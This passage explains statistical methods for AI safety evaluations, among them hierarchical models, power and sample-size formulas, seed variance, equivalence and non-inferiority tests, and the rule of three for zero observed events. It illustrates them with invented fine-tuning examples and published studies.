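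With an estimated effect of 4 points, the 95% interval includes zero in every row. It runs from −0.2 to 8.2 points for the paired comparison of the two models, and from −3.2 to 11.2 points for the recipe with only one seed.

### Hierarchical models

So far, the team has either merged the scenarios into one average or looked at each separately. A *hierarchical model*, also called a multilevel or mixed-effects model, is a compromise between the two. It assumes that the groups in the data differ but come from a common distribution, and it uses all the groups to improve the estimate for each one. Statisticians call this partial pooling. It moves each group's estimate towards the common average, which is called *shrinkage*. The estimate moves a lot if the group has little data and hardly at all if it has plenty.

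In its simplest form, the estimate for a scenario is a weighted average:

estimate = w × (scenario's own rate) + (1 − w) × (average rate)

w = V_between / (V_between + V_run/K)

V_between is the variance between scenarios, V_run is the variance between runs of the same scenario, and K is the number of runs. For the original model in the invented example, V_between is 0.027, V_run is 0.063, and the average rate is 12%. The table shows the estimates for a scenario in which half of the runs were unsafe.

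| Unsafe runs in the invented scenario | Weight on its own rate | Estimated rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 2 | 0.46 | 30% |
| 5 of 10 | 0.81 | 43% |
| 50 of 100 | 0.98 | 49% |

When one of a scenario's two runs is unsafe, pooling moves the estimate of its unsafe rate more than halfway from 50% to the average across scenarios, because most scenarios are not dangerous and two runs are weak evidence that this one is. The estimate barely moves when 50 of 100 runs are unsafe, because that is strong evidence.

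Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *HiBayES*, apply this approach to AI evaluations. They work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models. In simplified form, their model for several groups of questions is

correct answers in group *j* ~ Binomial(n_j, p_j)

log( p_j / (1 − p_j) ) = θ_j

θ_j ~ Normal(μ, σ)

The first line treats the number of correct answers as the result of n_j attempts with success probability p_j. The second converts that probability to a scale without upper or lower limits, so no estimate can fall below 0% or exceed 100%. The third assumes the groups vary around a common mean μ with standard deviation σ. The method is Bayesian, meaning the evaluator starts with a range of plausible values for μ and σ, called a *prior*, and updates it with the data.

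In one test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 47% on 1,257 coding questions and 84% on 6,768 reasoning questions. The average over all the questions is about 78%, close to the reasoning score because there were about five times as many reasoning questions. Luettgau and colleagues used a model that put overall performance midway between the two domains. Averaging the two domain scores gives a similar answer, about 66%, but they argue that this wouldn't provide a reliable standard error.

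They also argue that conventional error bars are misleadingly narrow, but their evidence for this is weak. They compare bars of one standard error with their own 95% intervals, which would be about twice as wide even if the two methods agreed. A conventional 95% interval for the coding score is 44% to 50%, and theirs is 44% to 49%. With over a thousand questions in each group, the hierarchical model makes almost no difference to the individual scores. It helps with the overall estimate and with groups that have little data.

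In another test, closer to a typical safety evaluation, they ran four AI models on the 165 tasks of GAIA, a test for AI agents, with about ten attempts per task in each configuration. Most tasks had a success rate of either 0 or 1. A beta-binomial model, a statistical model that draws each task's success rate from a distribution allowing many values near 0 and 1, fitted these results better than a binomial model. Rates of unsafe behaviour often follow a similar pattern.

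NIST also recommends hierarchical models as an option. In its tests of 22 language models on three benchmarks, a hierarchical model could estimate generalized accuracy (performance on all similar questions) more precisely than simple averaging. The improvement depends on additional assumptions about how question difficulty varies, though the method provides some ways to check them. A hierarchical model can also show differences that an average hides. For example, the language models scored about 83% on both questions about data tables and questions about logical fallacies. But their answers to each table question were more consistent from run to run, and their scores varied more from one table question to another than they did across the fallacy questions.

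Evaluators disagree about whether these models suit small tests. Luettgau and colleagues recommend them particularly for groups with fewer than 20 observations, where they consider Miller's methods unreliable. Arawjo says mixed models are hard to fit to small evaluation datasets. Both views have merit. Partial pooling stabilises the estimates for small groups, but when there are few groups, the data constrain σ only weakly and the result depends heavily on the prior. In the two-domain test, the prior for σ favours small differences between domains. Thousands of questions outweighed that prior, but with 20 runs per group it would pull the estimates much closer together.

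Shrinkage produces better estimates on average across scenarios, but it can understate the risk in an exceptional scenario, which may be the one that causes harm. Two unsafe runs out of two might be a fluke, or they might come from the only scenario in which the model has access to a company's bank account. An evaluator who expects such exceptions can include known features of the scenarios in the statistical model, so that estimates for high-risk scenarios shrink towards those for other high-risk scenarios rather than towards the overall average.

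### Fixed and random effects

Whether differences between groups count as noise depends on the claim. If the claim concerns only the groups the team tested, statisticians treat those groups as *fixed effects*. If the groups represent a larger population, statisticians treat them as *random effects*, and the variation between them adds to the uncertainty.

In the invented example, the team might want to know only whether the fine-tuned model is safer on these 40 scenarios, perhaps because they cover every task the model will perform. Differences between scenarios are then no longer a source of error, which leaves only the variance between runs and a standard error of √(0.126/400), or 1.8 points. The p-value falls to about 0.02, so the same 800 runs give a significant result for these scenarios but not for similar situations in general. A team has to choose which claim to test before it sees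 which is significant.

Military testers have a similar problem when they can test a system on only a few days. *The Purpose of Mixed-Effects Models in Test and Evaluation*, published by Mobility Engineering Tech, recommends treating each day as a random deviation from an overall mean, so that the results can apply to other days.

The choice matters even more when a team pools several models. In another invented case, the team applies its recipe to four original models and tests each on separate scenarios. The unsafe rate falls by 10, 6 and 2 points for three models and rises by 2 points for the fourth. Each result has a standard error of 2 points, and the average reduction is again 4 points.

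If the team cares only about these four fine-tuned models, the standard error of the average is 2/√4, or 1 point, and the 95% interval is 2 to 6 points. To predict the average effect on other models, it has to use the spread of the four results, which have a standard deviation of 5.2 points. The standard error is then 5.2/√4, or 2.6 points. With only four results, the standard deviation is itself uncertain, so the interval has to extend 3.18 standard errors to either side instead of 1.96, which gives −4.2 to 12.2 points. The recipe clearly helped these four models on average, but the team can't tell from these data whether it would help others.

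Even the wider interval assumes that the four models resemble a random sample of the models the recipe might be used on. Researchers usually choose models that are convenient or cheap, and several may come from the same developer. Four versions of one model provide less evidence about other models than four unrelated ones.

### Weighting and Simpson's paradox

A plain average over runs weights each group by its number of runs, even if the evaluator never chose those weights. If the two arms have different mixes of scenarios, this weighting can reverse the result, which is known as *Simpson's paradox*. The following numbers are invented and separate from the main example.

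| Invented case | Original model: unsafe runs | Fine-tuned model: unsafe runs |
|---|---|---|
| Routine scenarios | 6 of 300 (2%) | 1 of 100 (1%) |
| High-risk scenarios | 40 of 100 (40%) | 90 of 300 (30%) |
| All runs | 46 of 400 (11.5%) | 91 of 400 (22.8%) |

The fine-tuned model is safer in both kinds of scenario, but its overall unsafe rate is twice the original's because three quarters of its runs were high-risk. Weighting the two kinds of scenario equally gives unsafe rates of 21% for the original model and 15.5% for the fine-tuned one. If the original model had the larger share of high-risk runs instead, a fine-tune with no effect could look effective.

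A team can prevent this by running both arms on the same scenarios the same number of times. But the mix of scenarios can still change if the team discards some runs afterwards. For example, a fine-tuned agent might break down more often in high-risk scenarios, and leaving out those runs would make it look safer in a plain average. Averaging within each scenario first restores the balance, but it can't show how the agent would have behaved in the runs that broke down.

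Equal weights are not always best either. A developer who wants to predict the number of unsafe actions after release should weight scenarios by how often users will encounter them. One who worries about severe harm may give more weight to rare but dangerous cases. If the fine-tune helps in every group, any set of weights will show an improvement, as long as both arms use the same weights. If it helps in some groups and hurts in others, the sign of the overall effect can depend on the weights.

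The same problem arises when a team combines several evaluations. Wang suggests dividing the difference in each evaluation by its standard error, which gives a z-score, and combining the z-scores as follows:

combined z = Σ_i w_i z_i / √(Σ_i w_i²)

Setting every w_i to 1 gives each evaluation equal weight, and setting w_i to the square root of its number of questions gives each question equal weight. In a hypothetical example, an evaluation with 10,000 questions has a z-score of 0.5 and one with 100 questions has a z-score of 2.5. Weighting the evaluations equally gives a combined z-score of 2.1, which is significant, while weighting the questions equally gives 0.7, which is not. Wang recommends weighting evaluations equally as a starting point, because different evaluations may measure different abilities. The combined z-score indicates only whether there is evidence of an overall effect,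 not how large the effect is.

### Averages that hide opposite effects

An intervention can also have opposite effects in different scenarios, even when both arms have the same mix of scenarios. In the main invented example, the fine-tune could lower the unsafe rate by 8 points in 30 scenarios and raise it by 8 points in the other 10, and the average reduction would still be 4 points. This would fit the example's assumptions, which imply that the fine-tune's effect in a given scenario typically differs from its average effect by about 7 points.

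Wang gives a more extreme example from tests of ability. Model A has a 10% chance of answering any question correctly. Model B always answers half of the questions correctly and always fails the other half. B has the higher average, 50% against 10%. But if a user can check the answers reliably and let the models retry as often as necessary, A will eventually solve every question, while B will never get beyond half. An attacker can also try repeatedly, so a model that is unsafe in 10% of runs of every scenario may be more dangerous than one that is always unsafe in half of the scenarios and always safe in the rest, even though the first model has a much lower average unsafe rate.

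An intervention can also have opposite effects on different models. In one experiment, the same scaffold moved two models by −16.8 and +18.8 points, which average to a gain of 1 point. Averaging over more runs would have measured that 1 point more precisely without revealing the scaffold's large effect on each model.

An evaluator can look for opposite effects by plotting the difference for each scenario and each model. Some differences will have the opposite sign by chance. In the invented example, with ten runs per arm, noise between runs alone gives each scenario's difference a standard error of about 11 points, so an observed increase of 10 points in one scenario could easily be due to chance. To check whether the effect really varies, the evaluator can compare the variance of the observed differences with the variance expected from that noise, or fit a hierarchical model that estimates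 how much the true effect varies.

### One average or separate results

The best argument for a single headline average is that separate results are noisy and easy to misread. Suppose a recipe lowers the unsafe rate by exactly 4 points in each of four models, with a standard error of 2.1 points for each. Each model then has slightly less than a 50% chance of showing a significant improvement, and if the tests are independent, all four will do so only about 5% of the time. A team that reports the models separately would probably conclude that the recipe works on some but not others, even though the effect is identical. The average would have a standard error of about 1 point and would almost certainly show a significant improvement. Choosing the headline average in advance also prevents the team from emphasising whichever model gave the best result.

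The argument for reporting each model separately is that companies deploy individual models, so a company using the one model that the recipe made worse gains nothing from the improvement in the other three. The average also depends on which models the researchers happened to include. Adding two more from a family that responds well would raise the average without making the recipe better.

A developer deciding whether to release a particular model should give that model's own result the most weight and use evidence from similar models to reduce the noise. A claim about a recipe should lead with the average effect, reported with the estimated variation between models. An average reduction of 4 points is a good reason to adopt a recipe if nearly all models improve by 3 to 5 points. If the same average comes from effects ranging from a 10-point reduction to a 2-point increase, other laboratories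 should test the recipe on their own models before relying on it.

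## How many runs, scenarios and training seeds are needed

In the invented example, the paired comparison of the two models has a standard error of 2.1 points. If the fine-tune truly lowers the unsafe rate by 4 points, a comparison of this size will give a significant result only 47% of the time. This probability is the comparison's *statistical power*, the chance that a test detects an effect of a given size when the effect exists. Researchers usually aim for at least 80%, though that number is only a convention. A team can calculate power before starting any runs, and can use the same formula to work out how many runs it needs to reach a given power.

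### The power formula

The simplest case is two agents that each make *n* passes through the same tasks. Let σ be the standard deviation between passes of one agent, and Δ the true difference between the agents' average scores. Each average has a variance of σ²/n, so for the difference between the two

standard error = σ√(2/n)

The difference is significant at the 5% level if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. If Δ were exactly 1.96 standard errors, the observed difference would land beyond that threshold only half the time. For 80% power, Δ has to lie another 0.84 standard errors above the threshold, because 80% of a normal distribution lies above a point 0.84 standard deviations below its mean. This gives

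Δ = (1.96 + 0.84) × σ√(2/n)

Solving for n produces the formula that Bjarnason and colleagues use:

n = 2 (z_α/2 + z_β)² σ² / Δ²

The term z_α/2 is 1.96 at the 5% significance level and 2.58 at the 1% level, and z_β is 0.84 for 80% power and 1.64 for 95%. With the usual choices of 5% significance and 80% power, the formula reduces to about 15.7 σ²/Δ². The number of passes therefore quadruples if the effect halves or the noise doubles.

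In the coding experiment, the median spread between passes was 1.5 points. At that spread, detecting a 2-point difference takes 9 passes per agent (15.7 × 1.5²/2² = 8.8, rounded up), and detecting a 1-point difference takes 36 (35.3, rounded up). The table shows the passes needed per agent for the quietest, median and noisiest configurations.

| True difference | Spread of 0.7 points | Spread of 1.5 points | Spread of 1.8 points |
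|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8 | 36 | 51 |
| 2 points | 2 | 9 | 13 |
| 5 points | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The smallest entries are too low because the formula assumes that the team already knows σ, which cannot be estimated from a single pass. The formula also assumes that pass scores are roughly normally distributed. Scores from 11 of the 12 configurations were consistent with that, but ten passes are too few to reveal a modest departure from normality.

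A team with a fixed number of passes can solve for Δ instead. The result is the *minimum detectable effect*, the smallest true difference that the comparison would detect with the chosen power. For ten passes per agent and a spread of 1.5 points, it is about 1.9 points.

These figures all apply to a fixed set of tasks. Thirty-six passes can be enough to show that one agent solves more of these 500 problems, but data noise also matters for similar new problems. If prediction noise were about six times the data noise, as Wang found for two closely related models on this test, 36 passes per agent would detect a 1-point advantage on new problems only about half the time, instead of 80%. Power would probably be even lower for less closely related agents.

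### 584 runs of one task

Some teams care only about a single task of their own. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, gave coding agents one task, improving a program that predicts whether a US flight will leave at least 15 minutes late. They scored each finished program on a million flights the agents never saw. The score was the chance that the program ranks a late flight above an on-time one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect program scores 1.

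They first ran six scaffolds (which they call agents) on six models, three times per pairing. They then ran three of the scaffolds on two models, 52 times per pairing, and did the same on a larger model from the same family as one of the two. In total, they made 584 runs.

The scores of identical runs typically had a standard deviation of 0.0107, which is larger than the 0.0095 gap between the highest and lowest average scores of the six pairings in the second stage. When Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka compared three runs of one scaffold with three of another on the same model, the weaker scaffold scored higher in 28% to 44% of the possible draws.

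The larger model scored 0.0091 higher on average, a bit less than one standard deviation. Detecting that difference takes about 21 runs of each model, according to the power formula with its multiplier rounded up to 16. Separating the best and worst scaffolds takes about 39 runs of each scaffold on the larger model and 113 on the smaller one. The full experiment, with roughly 150 usable runs per model, left little doubt that the larger model was better, but a team that ran each model once would have preferred the smaller one 28% of the time.

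The figures of 39 and 113 are probably too low for planning, because they are based on the widest gaps between scaffolds, which the researchers picked after seeing the results. The model upgrade was a planned comparison, so it doesn't have this problem, but the size of its effect depended on the test data. On flights from the following year, the larger model's advantage shrank to 0.44 standard deviations, and the number of runs needed rose to about 82 per model.

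A few extreme runs can also change how many runs are needed. Ten of the 312 runs in the second stage broke the task's data rules, and they included the seven highest scores. Including them raises the typical standard deviation to 0.0133, which would increase the required number of runs by about half. A safety evaluator often can't exclude such runs, since they may show the behaviour under test.

### More runs or more scenarios

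For a claim about new situations, the calculation needs a separate term for the scenarios. Miller gives the number of scenarios as

N = (z_α/2 + z_β)² × (ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B) / δ²

Here δ is the effect the team wants to detect, and ω² is the variance across scenarios of the true difference between the arms. For arms A and B, the variances between runs of the same scenario are σ_A² and σ_B², and the numbers of runs per scenario are K_A and K_B. The formula is the paired standard error from the previous section, solved for the number of scenarios.

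In the invented example, ω² is 0.0054, each arm's variance between runs is 0.063, and δ is 0.04. With 10 runs per scenario in each arm, the team needs 89 scenarios (7.85 × 0.018/0.0016 = 88.3, rounded up). If it keeps its 40 scenarios, it needs about 46 runs per scenario in each arm, more than four times its original number.

Rearranging the formula gives the minimum detectable effect:

δ = (z_α/2 + z_β) × √((ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B) / N)

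The minimum detectable effect for the team's original design is 5.9 points. Unlimited runs would remove the two run terms but leave ω²/N, so with 40 scenarios it could not fall below about 3.3 points. With fewer than 27 scenarios, no number of runs would give 80% power to detect a 4-point effect in situations of this kind. For a claim about the 40 scenarios alone, ω² drops out and 16 runs per scenario in each arm are enough.

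Miller illustrates the same limit with a hypothetical test of 198 questions. Sampling ten answers per question instead of one lowers the minimum detectable effect from 13.2 to 7.5 points. In another example, with no noise between runs, detecting a 3-point difference takes 969 questions, so he suggests that new tests should have at least 1,000. Both examples contain the arithmetic slip noted earlier in his illustration of pairing. With the corrected variance, the minimum detectable effect in the first example falls from 12.9 to 6.8 points, and the second example requires 727 questions. 1,000 is still a reasonable order of magnitude, but it depends on assumed values that a team should replace with its own.

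### Training seeds

A claim about the recipe must also account for a third source of variance, the spread between training seeds, which is 3 points in the invented example. Even if the team measured each fine-tuned model perfectly, it would need at least five seeds (7.85 × 3²/4² = 4.4) to detect a 4-point average effect with 80% power. If it also had to estimate the spread from the same few models, a standard small-sample correction would raise the number to about seven. Comparing two recipes that both vary by 3 points would take nine seeds per recipe, because both averages are then uncertain.

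*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports a similar calculation for a 35-billion-parameter model. The researchers fine-tuned the model three times, changing only the seed, and found a standard deviation of 4.4 points between seeds. They estimate that detecting their largest effect, 6.3 points, would take about 11 seeds per arm, and that detecting an effect of 3.2 points would take about 40. These counts match the formula at 90% power. At 80% power, the formula gives 8 and 30 seeds per arm.

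However, three seeds give only a rough estimate of the spread. The 95% interval for the 4.4-point spread runs from 2.3 to 27.7, so detecting the 6.3-point effect could take anywhere from 3 to about 400 seeds. The number needed also depends on which behaviour the evaluator measures. The same three models all reasoned in Greek every time, so for that behaviour one seed would have given the same result as three.

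The team also has to repeat the step that causes the variation. When Chang and colleagues used one model to estimate the average jailbreak failure rate for a set of pretraining data, the standard error was 3.44 points, about as large as the typical difference between data sets. Comparing one model from each of two data sets ranked the data sets in the wrong order 23.4% of the time. Using three separate pretraining runs reduced the standard error to 1.99 points. Their variance shares imply that three safety-training seeds on a single pretraining run would have reduced it only to about 3 points, because the models would still share whatever was unusual about that run.

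By the same rough calculation, the safety-training seed alone contributes about 2 points of spread in their small models. If that figure applied to the hypothetical fine-tune, the minimum would fall from five seeds to two or three. A team without its own measurements should probably calculate the number of seeds for both values of the spread.

### Significant results from weak experiments are too large

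Low power also distorts the results that reach significance. Suppose the invented fine-tune lowers the unsafe rate by only 2 points, and the standard error is still 2.1. Power is then about 16%. An estimate has to exceed 1.96 standard errors, or about 4.2 points, to be significant, so every significant estimate in the right direction is at least twice the true effect, and these estimates average 5.3 points.

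| True effect in the invented example | Standard error | Power | Average significant estimate in the right direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 2.1 points | 16% | 5.3 points |
| 4 points | 2.1 points | 47% | 5.8 points |
| 4 points | 1.4 points | 80% | 4.5 points |

At 80% power the exaggeration is only about an eighth of the true effect, because most estimates near the truth are significant and so there is less selection. The larger exaggeration at low power occurs even without dishonesty if people publish or act on only the significant results.

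According to Jarmak, Card and colleagues (2020) found that many test sets in GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, were too small to detect the improvements that researchers had reported. Some of those improvements may be real, but their published sizes are likely to be too large.

Exaggerated estimates also lead follow-up experiments to use too few runs. If a second team chose just enough runs to detect the estimated 5.3-point effect with 80% power, it would detect the real 2-point effect less than 20% of the time. The team might then report a failure to replicate, even though the fine-tune works.

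Jarmak therefore advises teams to plan for the smallest effect that would change their decision, rather than the one they observed or hope to report. Putting an observed effect back into the power formula adds no information, because the resulting power depends only on the p-value. A two-sided p-value of 0.06 gives a power of about 47% in any experiment. The 47% at the start of this section is meaningful only because it assumes a true effect of 4 points.

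### Rare behaviour

When unsafe behaviour is rare, most runs are safe in both arms and say little about the difference. For independent runs in each arm, the required number is

n = (z_α/2 + z_β)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two unsafe rates. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5% takes 4,670 prompts per arm. The team would then expect about 47 unsafe runs in one arm and 23 in the other.

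Detecting a halving of a 12% rate takes about 350 runs per arm. For rare behaviour, the number of runs needed per arm to detect a halving is roughly 47 divided by the starting rate, so detecting a fall from 0.1% to 0.05% takes about 47,000. Rarer behaviour requires more runs because a smaller share of them are unsafe.

Kaur also estimated the power of eight existing test sets to detect a fall from 1% to 0.5%. Power ranged from 14.9% for XSTest, with 250 prompts, to 59.3% for a version of SafetyBench with 2,100. It was 22.6% for AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests. These figures are consistent with a one-sided test, which looks only for a decrease. A two-sided test would have less power. The test sets are only loosely comparable, because the 250 XSTest prompts measure whether models refuse harmless requests and SafetyBench is a multiple-choice test. Still, none of the eight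 is large enough to compare two models at rates this low.

Related prompts increase the required sample size. Kaur uses a standard correction that multiplies it by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts in each related group and ρ is the correlation within a group. With ten variants of each template and a correlation of 0.1, the multiplier is 1.9, which raises the required sample size from 4,670 to about 8,900.

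Giving both models the same prompts reduces the number of prompts needed. About 1,560 shared prompts would be enough in the best case, where each model's response to a given prompt never varies between runs and the fine-tune only removes unsafe responses. Random variation between runs reduces this advantage, so most real comparisons will need more prompts.

An evaluator can also choose scenarios that provoke the behaviour more often. If the original model acts unsafely in 12% of runs on these scenarios, detecting a halving of that rate takes hundreds of runs instead of thousands. But the result applies only to these scenarios, and the team needs a separate reason to believe that the fine-tune has a similar effect in ordinary use.

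### Dividing the budget

The compute or money needed for this many runs varies widely. Bjarnason and colleagues used about 3,500 GPU-hours for the 80 passes they ran on their own hardware, or roughly 44 per pass. At that rate, comparing two mid-sized agents would take about 800 GPU-hours to detect a 2-point difference and over 3,000 to detect a 1-point difference. In the flight-delay task, runs cost between $0.45 and $10.67 each at list prices, excluding reasoning tokens. Comparing two scaffolds would cost about $120 on the smaller model, which needs 113 runs per scaffold, and about $750 on the larger model, which needs 39.

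New scenarios cost money too, because someone has to write them, check them and build any tools they use. Suppose a scenario in the invented example costs $5 and a run costs 50 cents. The table compares ways to detect a 4-point effect with 80% power, ignoring training seeds.

| Runs per scenario in each arm (invented example) | Scenarios needed | Total runs | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 645 | 1,290 | $3,870 |
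| 3 | 233 | 1,398 | $1,864 |
| 10 | 89 | 1,780 | $1,335 |
| 46 | 40 | 3,680 | $2,040 |

If scenarios were free, the team should run each one once and use as many as possible, since a new scenario reduces both kinds of noise. As scenarios become more expensive, repeating them makes more sense. The cheapest number of repetitions is approximately

K = √( (variance between runs / variance between scenarios) × (cost of a scenario / cost of one run in each arm) )

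Both variances are those of the difference between the arms. In the invented example, the formula gives √((0.126/0.0054) × (5/1)), or about 11 runs. If a scenario cost $50, it would give about 34. Numbers close to the optimum work nearly as well, so a team doesn't need exact prices. The new scenarios have to be different situations, not close variants of the old ones.

Larsen recommends at least three answers per request in refusal tests. For Llama 3.1 8B, one answer matched the majority label from 20 answers 92.5% of the time, and three answers raised this to 95%. Both figures are somewhat inflated because the sampled answers were among the 20. They help in judging whether a model usually refuses a particular request, but the number of answers a comparison needs also depends on the number of scenarios. In the invented example, three runs per scenario would be plenty with 233 scenarios but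 far too few with 40.

For a claim about the recipe, extra seeds can be a bargain. The squared standard error is now the sum of three terms:

ω²/N + (σ_A² + σ_B²)/(N × K) + τ²/S

Here K is the number of runs per scenario in each arm, τ is the spread between seeds and S is the number of seeds. With five seeds, the seed term alone accounts for most of the error the team can accept, so the team would need about 755 scenarios with 10 runs each in both arms. With ten seeds, it would need about 159. Both figures treat the 3-point spread as known. The five additional fine-tunes save about 12,000 test runs, so they reduce the total compute if each uses less than about 2,400 runs would. The team also has about 600 fewer scenarios to write.

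That is often worthwhile for a small fine-tune but rarely possible for pretraining. Chang and colleagues cite an experiment with ten 7-billion-parameter models in which each pretraining run took about 15,000 GPU-hours.

All these plans depend on variances that the team has to estimate, usually from a pilot. Jarmak cites Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), who recommend at least 20 pilot runs. Even then, the estimated number of runs could be half of what is needed, so a sensible plan includes extra runs. The team should fix the final number before the main experiment, since stopping as soon as the result becomes significant produces extra false positives.

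If the team can't reach the required number, it can limit its claim to the scenarios it already has. With 40 scenarios and enough money for 1,280 runs, it could make 16 runs per scenario in each arm and have 80% power to detect a 4-point effect on those scenarios. The same runs would give it only about 58% power to detect a 4-point effect across situations of this kind in general.

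## What a null result or a count of zero can show

If the fine-tune in the invented example truly lowers the unsafe rate by 4 points, the team still has a 53% chance of finding no significant difference. The data wouldn't then support a claim that the fine-tune "had no effect", because "no significant difference" means only that chance could fairly easily have produced the result. The team has to rule out larger effects before it can say that any difference is too small to matter. No finite number of runs can show that a model never behaves in a certain way, because that would mean showing that the rate is exactly zero.

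Researchers often report a non-significant difference as the absence of an effect. In *Equivalence Tests*, a guide for psychologists, Lakens (2017) found the words "no effect" in 108 articles in one psychology journal. Almost all of them based that conclusion on a non-significant result.

*PresenceBench* (2026) evaluates how language models adapt to a user's state. Human raters found safety failures in 6 of 72 cases with an intervention and in 1 of 72 without it, a difference of 6.9 percentage points (95% interval −0.6 to 15.7, p = 0.116). The paper does not claim that the intervention made the models more or less safe, and treats the difference as a hypothesis for further testing. That seems right, since the interval includes both no effect and a large increase in failures.

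### Testing whether a difference is too small to matter

To show that a difference is negligible, a team first has to decide how large a difference would matter. This is the margin, m. An *equivalence test* checks whether the effect lies between −m and +m, usually with two one-sided tests. In one, the team assumes that the effect is −m or lower, and in the other that it is +m or higher. If the data contradict both assumptions, the team concludes that the effect lies in between. For an observed difference d, it calculates

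z_lower = (d + m) / standard error

z_upper = (d − m) / standard error

and concludes equivalence if z_lower is above 1.645 and z_upper is below −1.645. The cut-off is lower than the usual 1.96 because each test puts its whole 5% error rate in one direction. The true effect can't lie beyond both ends of the margin at once, so running two tests doesn't raise the risk of wrongly claiming equivalence above 5%. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, give the same rule in another form: the 90% confidence interval has to lie entirely inside the margin.

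Suppose the margin in the invented example is 2 points and both models show the same unsafe rate. With a standard error of 2.1 points, the 90% interval would run from −3.5 to 3.5 points, beyond the margin on both sides, and each one-sided test would have a p-value of 0.17. Identical rates are the most favorable result for equivalence, so no result from this comparison could establish equivalence within 2 points.

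The standard error would have to be below about 1.2 points, and even then the observed difference would have to be almost zero. To have an 80% chance of establishing equivalence when the true effect is zero, the team needs a larger experiment. Lakens's formula, applied to paired scenarios, is

N = (z_α + z_β/2)² × (variance of the differences) / m²

where z_α is 1.645 and z_β/2 is 1.28. With ten runs per scenario in each arm, that comes to 386 scenarios instead of 40. Detecting a 2-point effect with 80% power would take 354, so showing that an effect is negligible costs slightly more than finding one of the same size as the margin.

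The ordinary test and the equivalence test can give four combinations of results.

| Invented result, with a margin of 2 points | 95% interval | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points, standard error 2.1 | 0.8 to 9.2 | 1.5 to 8.5 | Significant, equivalence not shown |
| 0.5 points, standard error 0.7 | −0.9 to 1.9 | −0.7 to 1.7 | Not significant, equivalent |
| 1 point, standard error 0.4 | 0.2 to 1.8 | 0.3 to 1.7 | Significant and equivalent |
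| 4 points, standard error 2.1 | −0.2 to 8.2 | 0.5 to 7.5 | Undetermined |

The last row is the main invented example. Its 90% interval excludes zero, but the team chose a two-sided test at the 5% level, which corresponds to the 95% interval.

The third row is possible because a difference can be real and still too small to matter. This happens mostly in large experiments, though one scaffold in *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) also had a significant effect within a 2-point margin. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), which tests what language models can report about their own computation, has more than 11,000 paired trials, enough for even a trivial effect to be significant. The researchers therefore tested for equivalence instead.

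Developers often care about a change in only one direction. A developer that compresses a model to make it cheaper to run wants to know that the smaller version isn't much less safe, and would be happy if it were safer. A *non-inferiority test* is the one-sided form of the equivalence test and uses only the limit on the harmful side. In the invented example, the team can test whether the fine-tune raised the unsafe rate by 2 points or more. The test gives z = (4 + 2)/2.1, or about 2.8, with a one-sided p-value of about 0.002. The team can therefore rule out an increase that large, although it can't show a significant improvement.

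A model can pass a series of non-inferiority tests and still become much less safe. If each new version's unsafe rate only has to come within 2 points of the previous version's, five updates could raise the rate by almost 10 points. Comparing every version with the same original model prevents this.

### Choosing the margin

Tomek and colleagues say there is no universal rule for choosing a margin, because the choice depends on the consequences of acting on the result. Some fields have a standard margin, but AI safety does not. In drug testing, two versions of a drug count as equivalent if the 90% interval for the ratio between their absorption measurements lies between 0.80 and 1.25.

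When theory and practice offer no guidance, Lakens suggests using the smallest effect that the researchers have enough power to study as the margin. This makes sense for psychologists with limited budgets but is a poor rule for safety, because the smallest experiments would get the widest margins. In the invented example, the margin would be about 6.2 points, so the team could call a fine-tune's effect negligible even if it halved the unsafe rate from 12% to 6%.

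The people who decide whether to deploy the model and are accountable for the harm it does should set the margin before anyone sees the results. *Safety Under Scaffolding* used 2 percentage points, the smallest difference that the researchers thought could plausibly affect a deployment decision. A developer trying to show that a cheaper model is still safe has an incentive to choose a wide margin, so there is a good case for having a regulator or another outside body set it. The starting rate also matters, because a 2-point margin is a sixth of a 12% unsafe rate but would let a 1% rate nearly triple.

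A null result is much weaker evidence when researchers choose the margin for a negligible effect after seeing the results. *PRISM* (2026), which studied interventions on the internal activity of models that use tools, found that five effects all fell within a margin of 7 points. The researchers adopted that margin at a reviewer's suggestion after seeing the main results, so they labelled the finding exploratory.

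A team without a margin can still report which effects its data rule out. In the invented example, it could say that the fine-tune doesn't lower the unsafe rate by more than 7.5 points. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) calls such figures exclusion bounds, to distinguish them from claims of equivalence. One of its replications found an effect of just −0.08 standard deviations but could exclude only effects beyond 0.43. The researchers called that result inconclusive rather than null.

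### No unsafe runs

Suppose a model completes 300 independent runs without a single unsafe action. If its true unsafe rate is p, the probability of this is (1 − p) multiplied by itself 300 times. The highest rate that is still reasonably consistent with the data is the one at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

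p ≈ 3/n

If no unsafe action occurs in n independent runs, the 95% upper confidence limit on the rate of unsafe actions is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. For 300 runs the limit is 1%, and the exact calculation gives 0.99%. If the model carries out 100,000 tasks of this kind a day, up to about 1,000 unsafe actions a day would still be consistent with the test result.

The rule is well known in medicine. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who have performed a procedure on more than 30 patients without a disastrous complication. At 99% confidence, the 3 in the rule becomes 4.6, so the upper limit for 300 runs rises from 1% to 1.5%.

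This limit is deliberately pessimistic, and *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns against using it to compare interventions. If one model has no unsafe actions in 300 runs and another has none in 3,000, their limits are 1% and 0.1%. The second limit is lower because that model had ten times as many runs, so the model isn't necessarily ten times safer.

A fall to zero isn't necessarily statistically significant either. If the original model acted unsafely in 3 of 300 runs and the fine-tuned one in none of 300, Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts, gives a p-value of 0.25. The fall would be significant at the 5% level only if the original model had acted unsafely in at least six runs.

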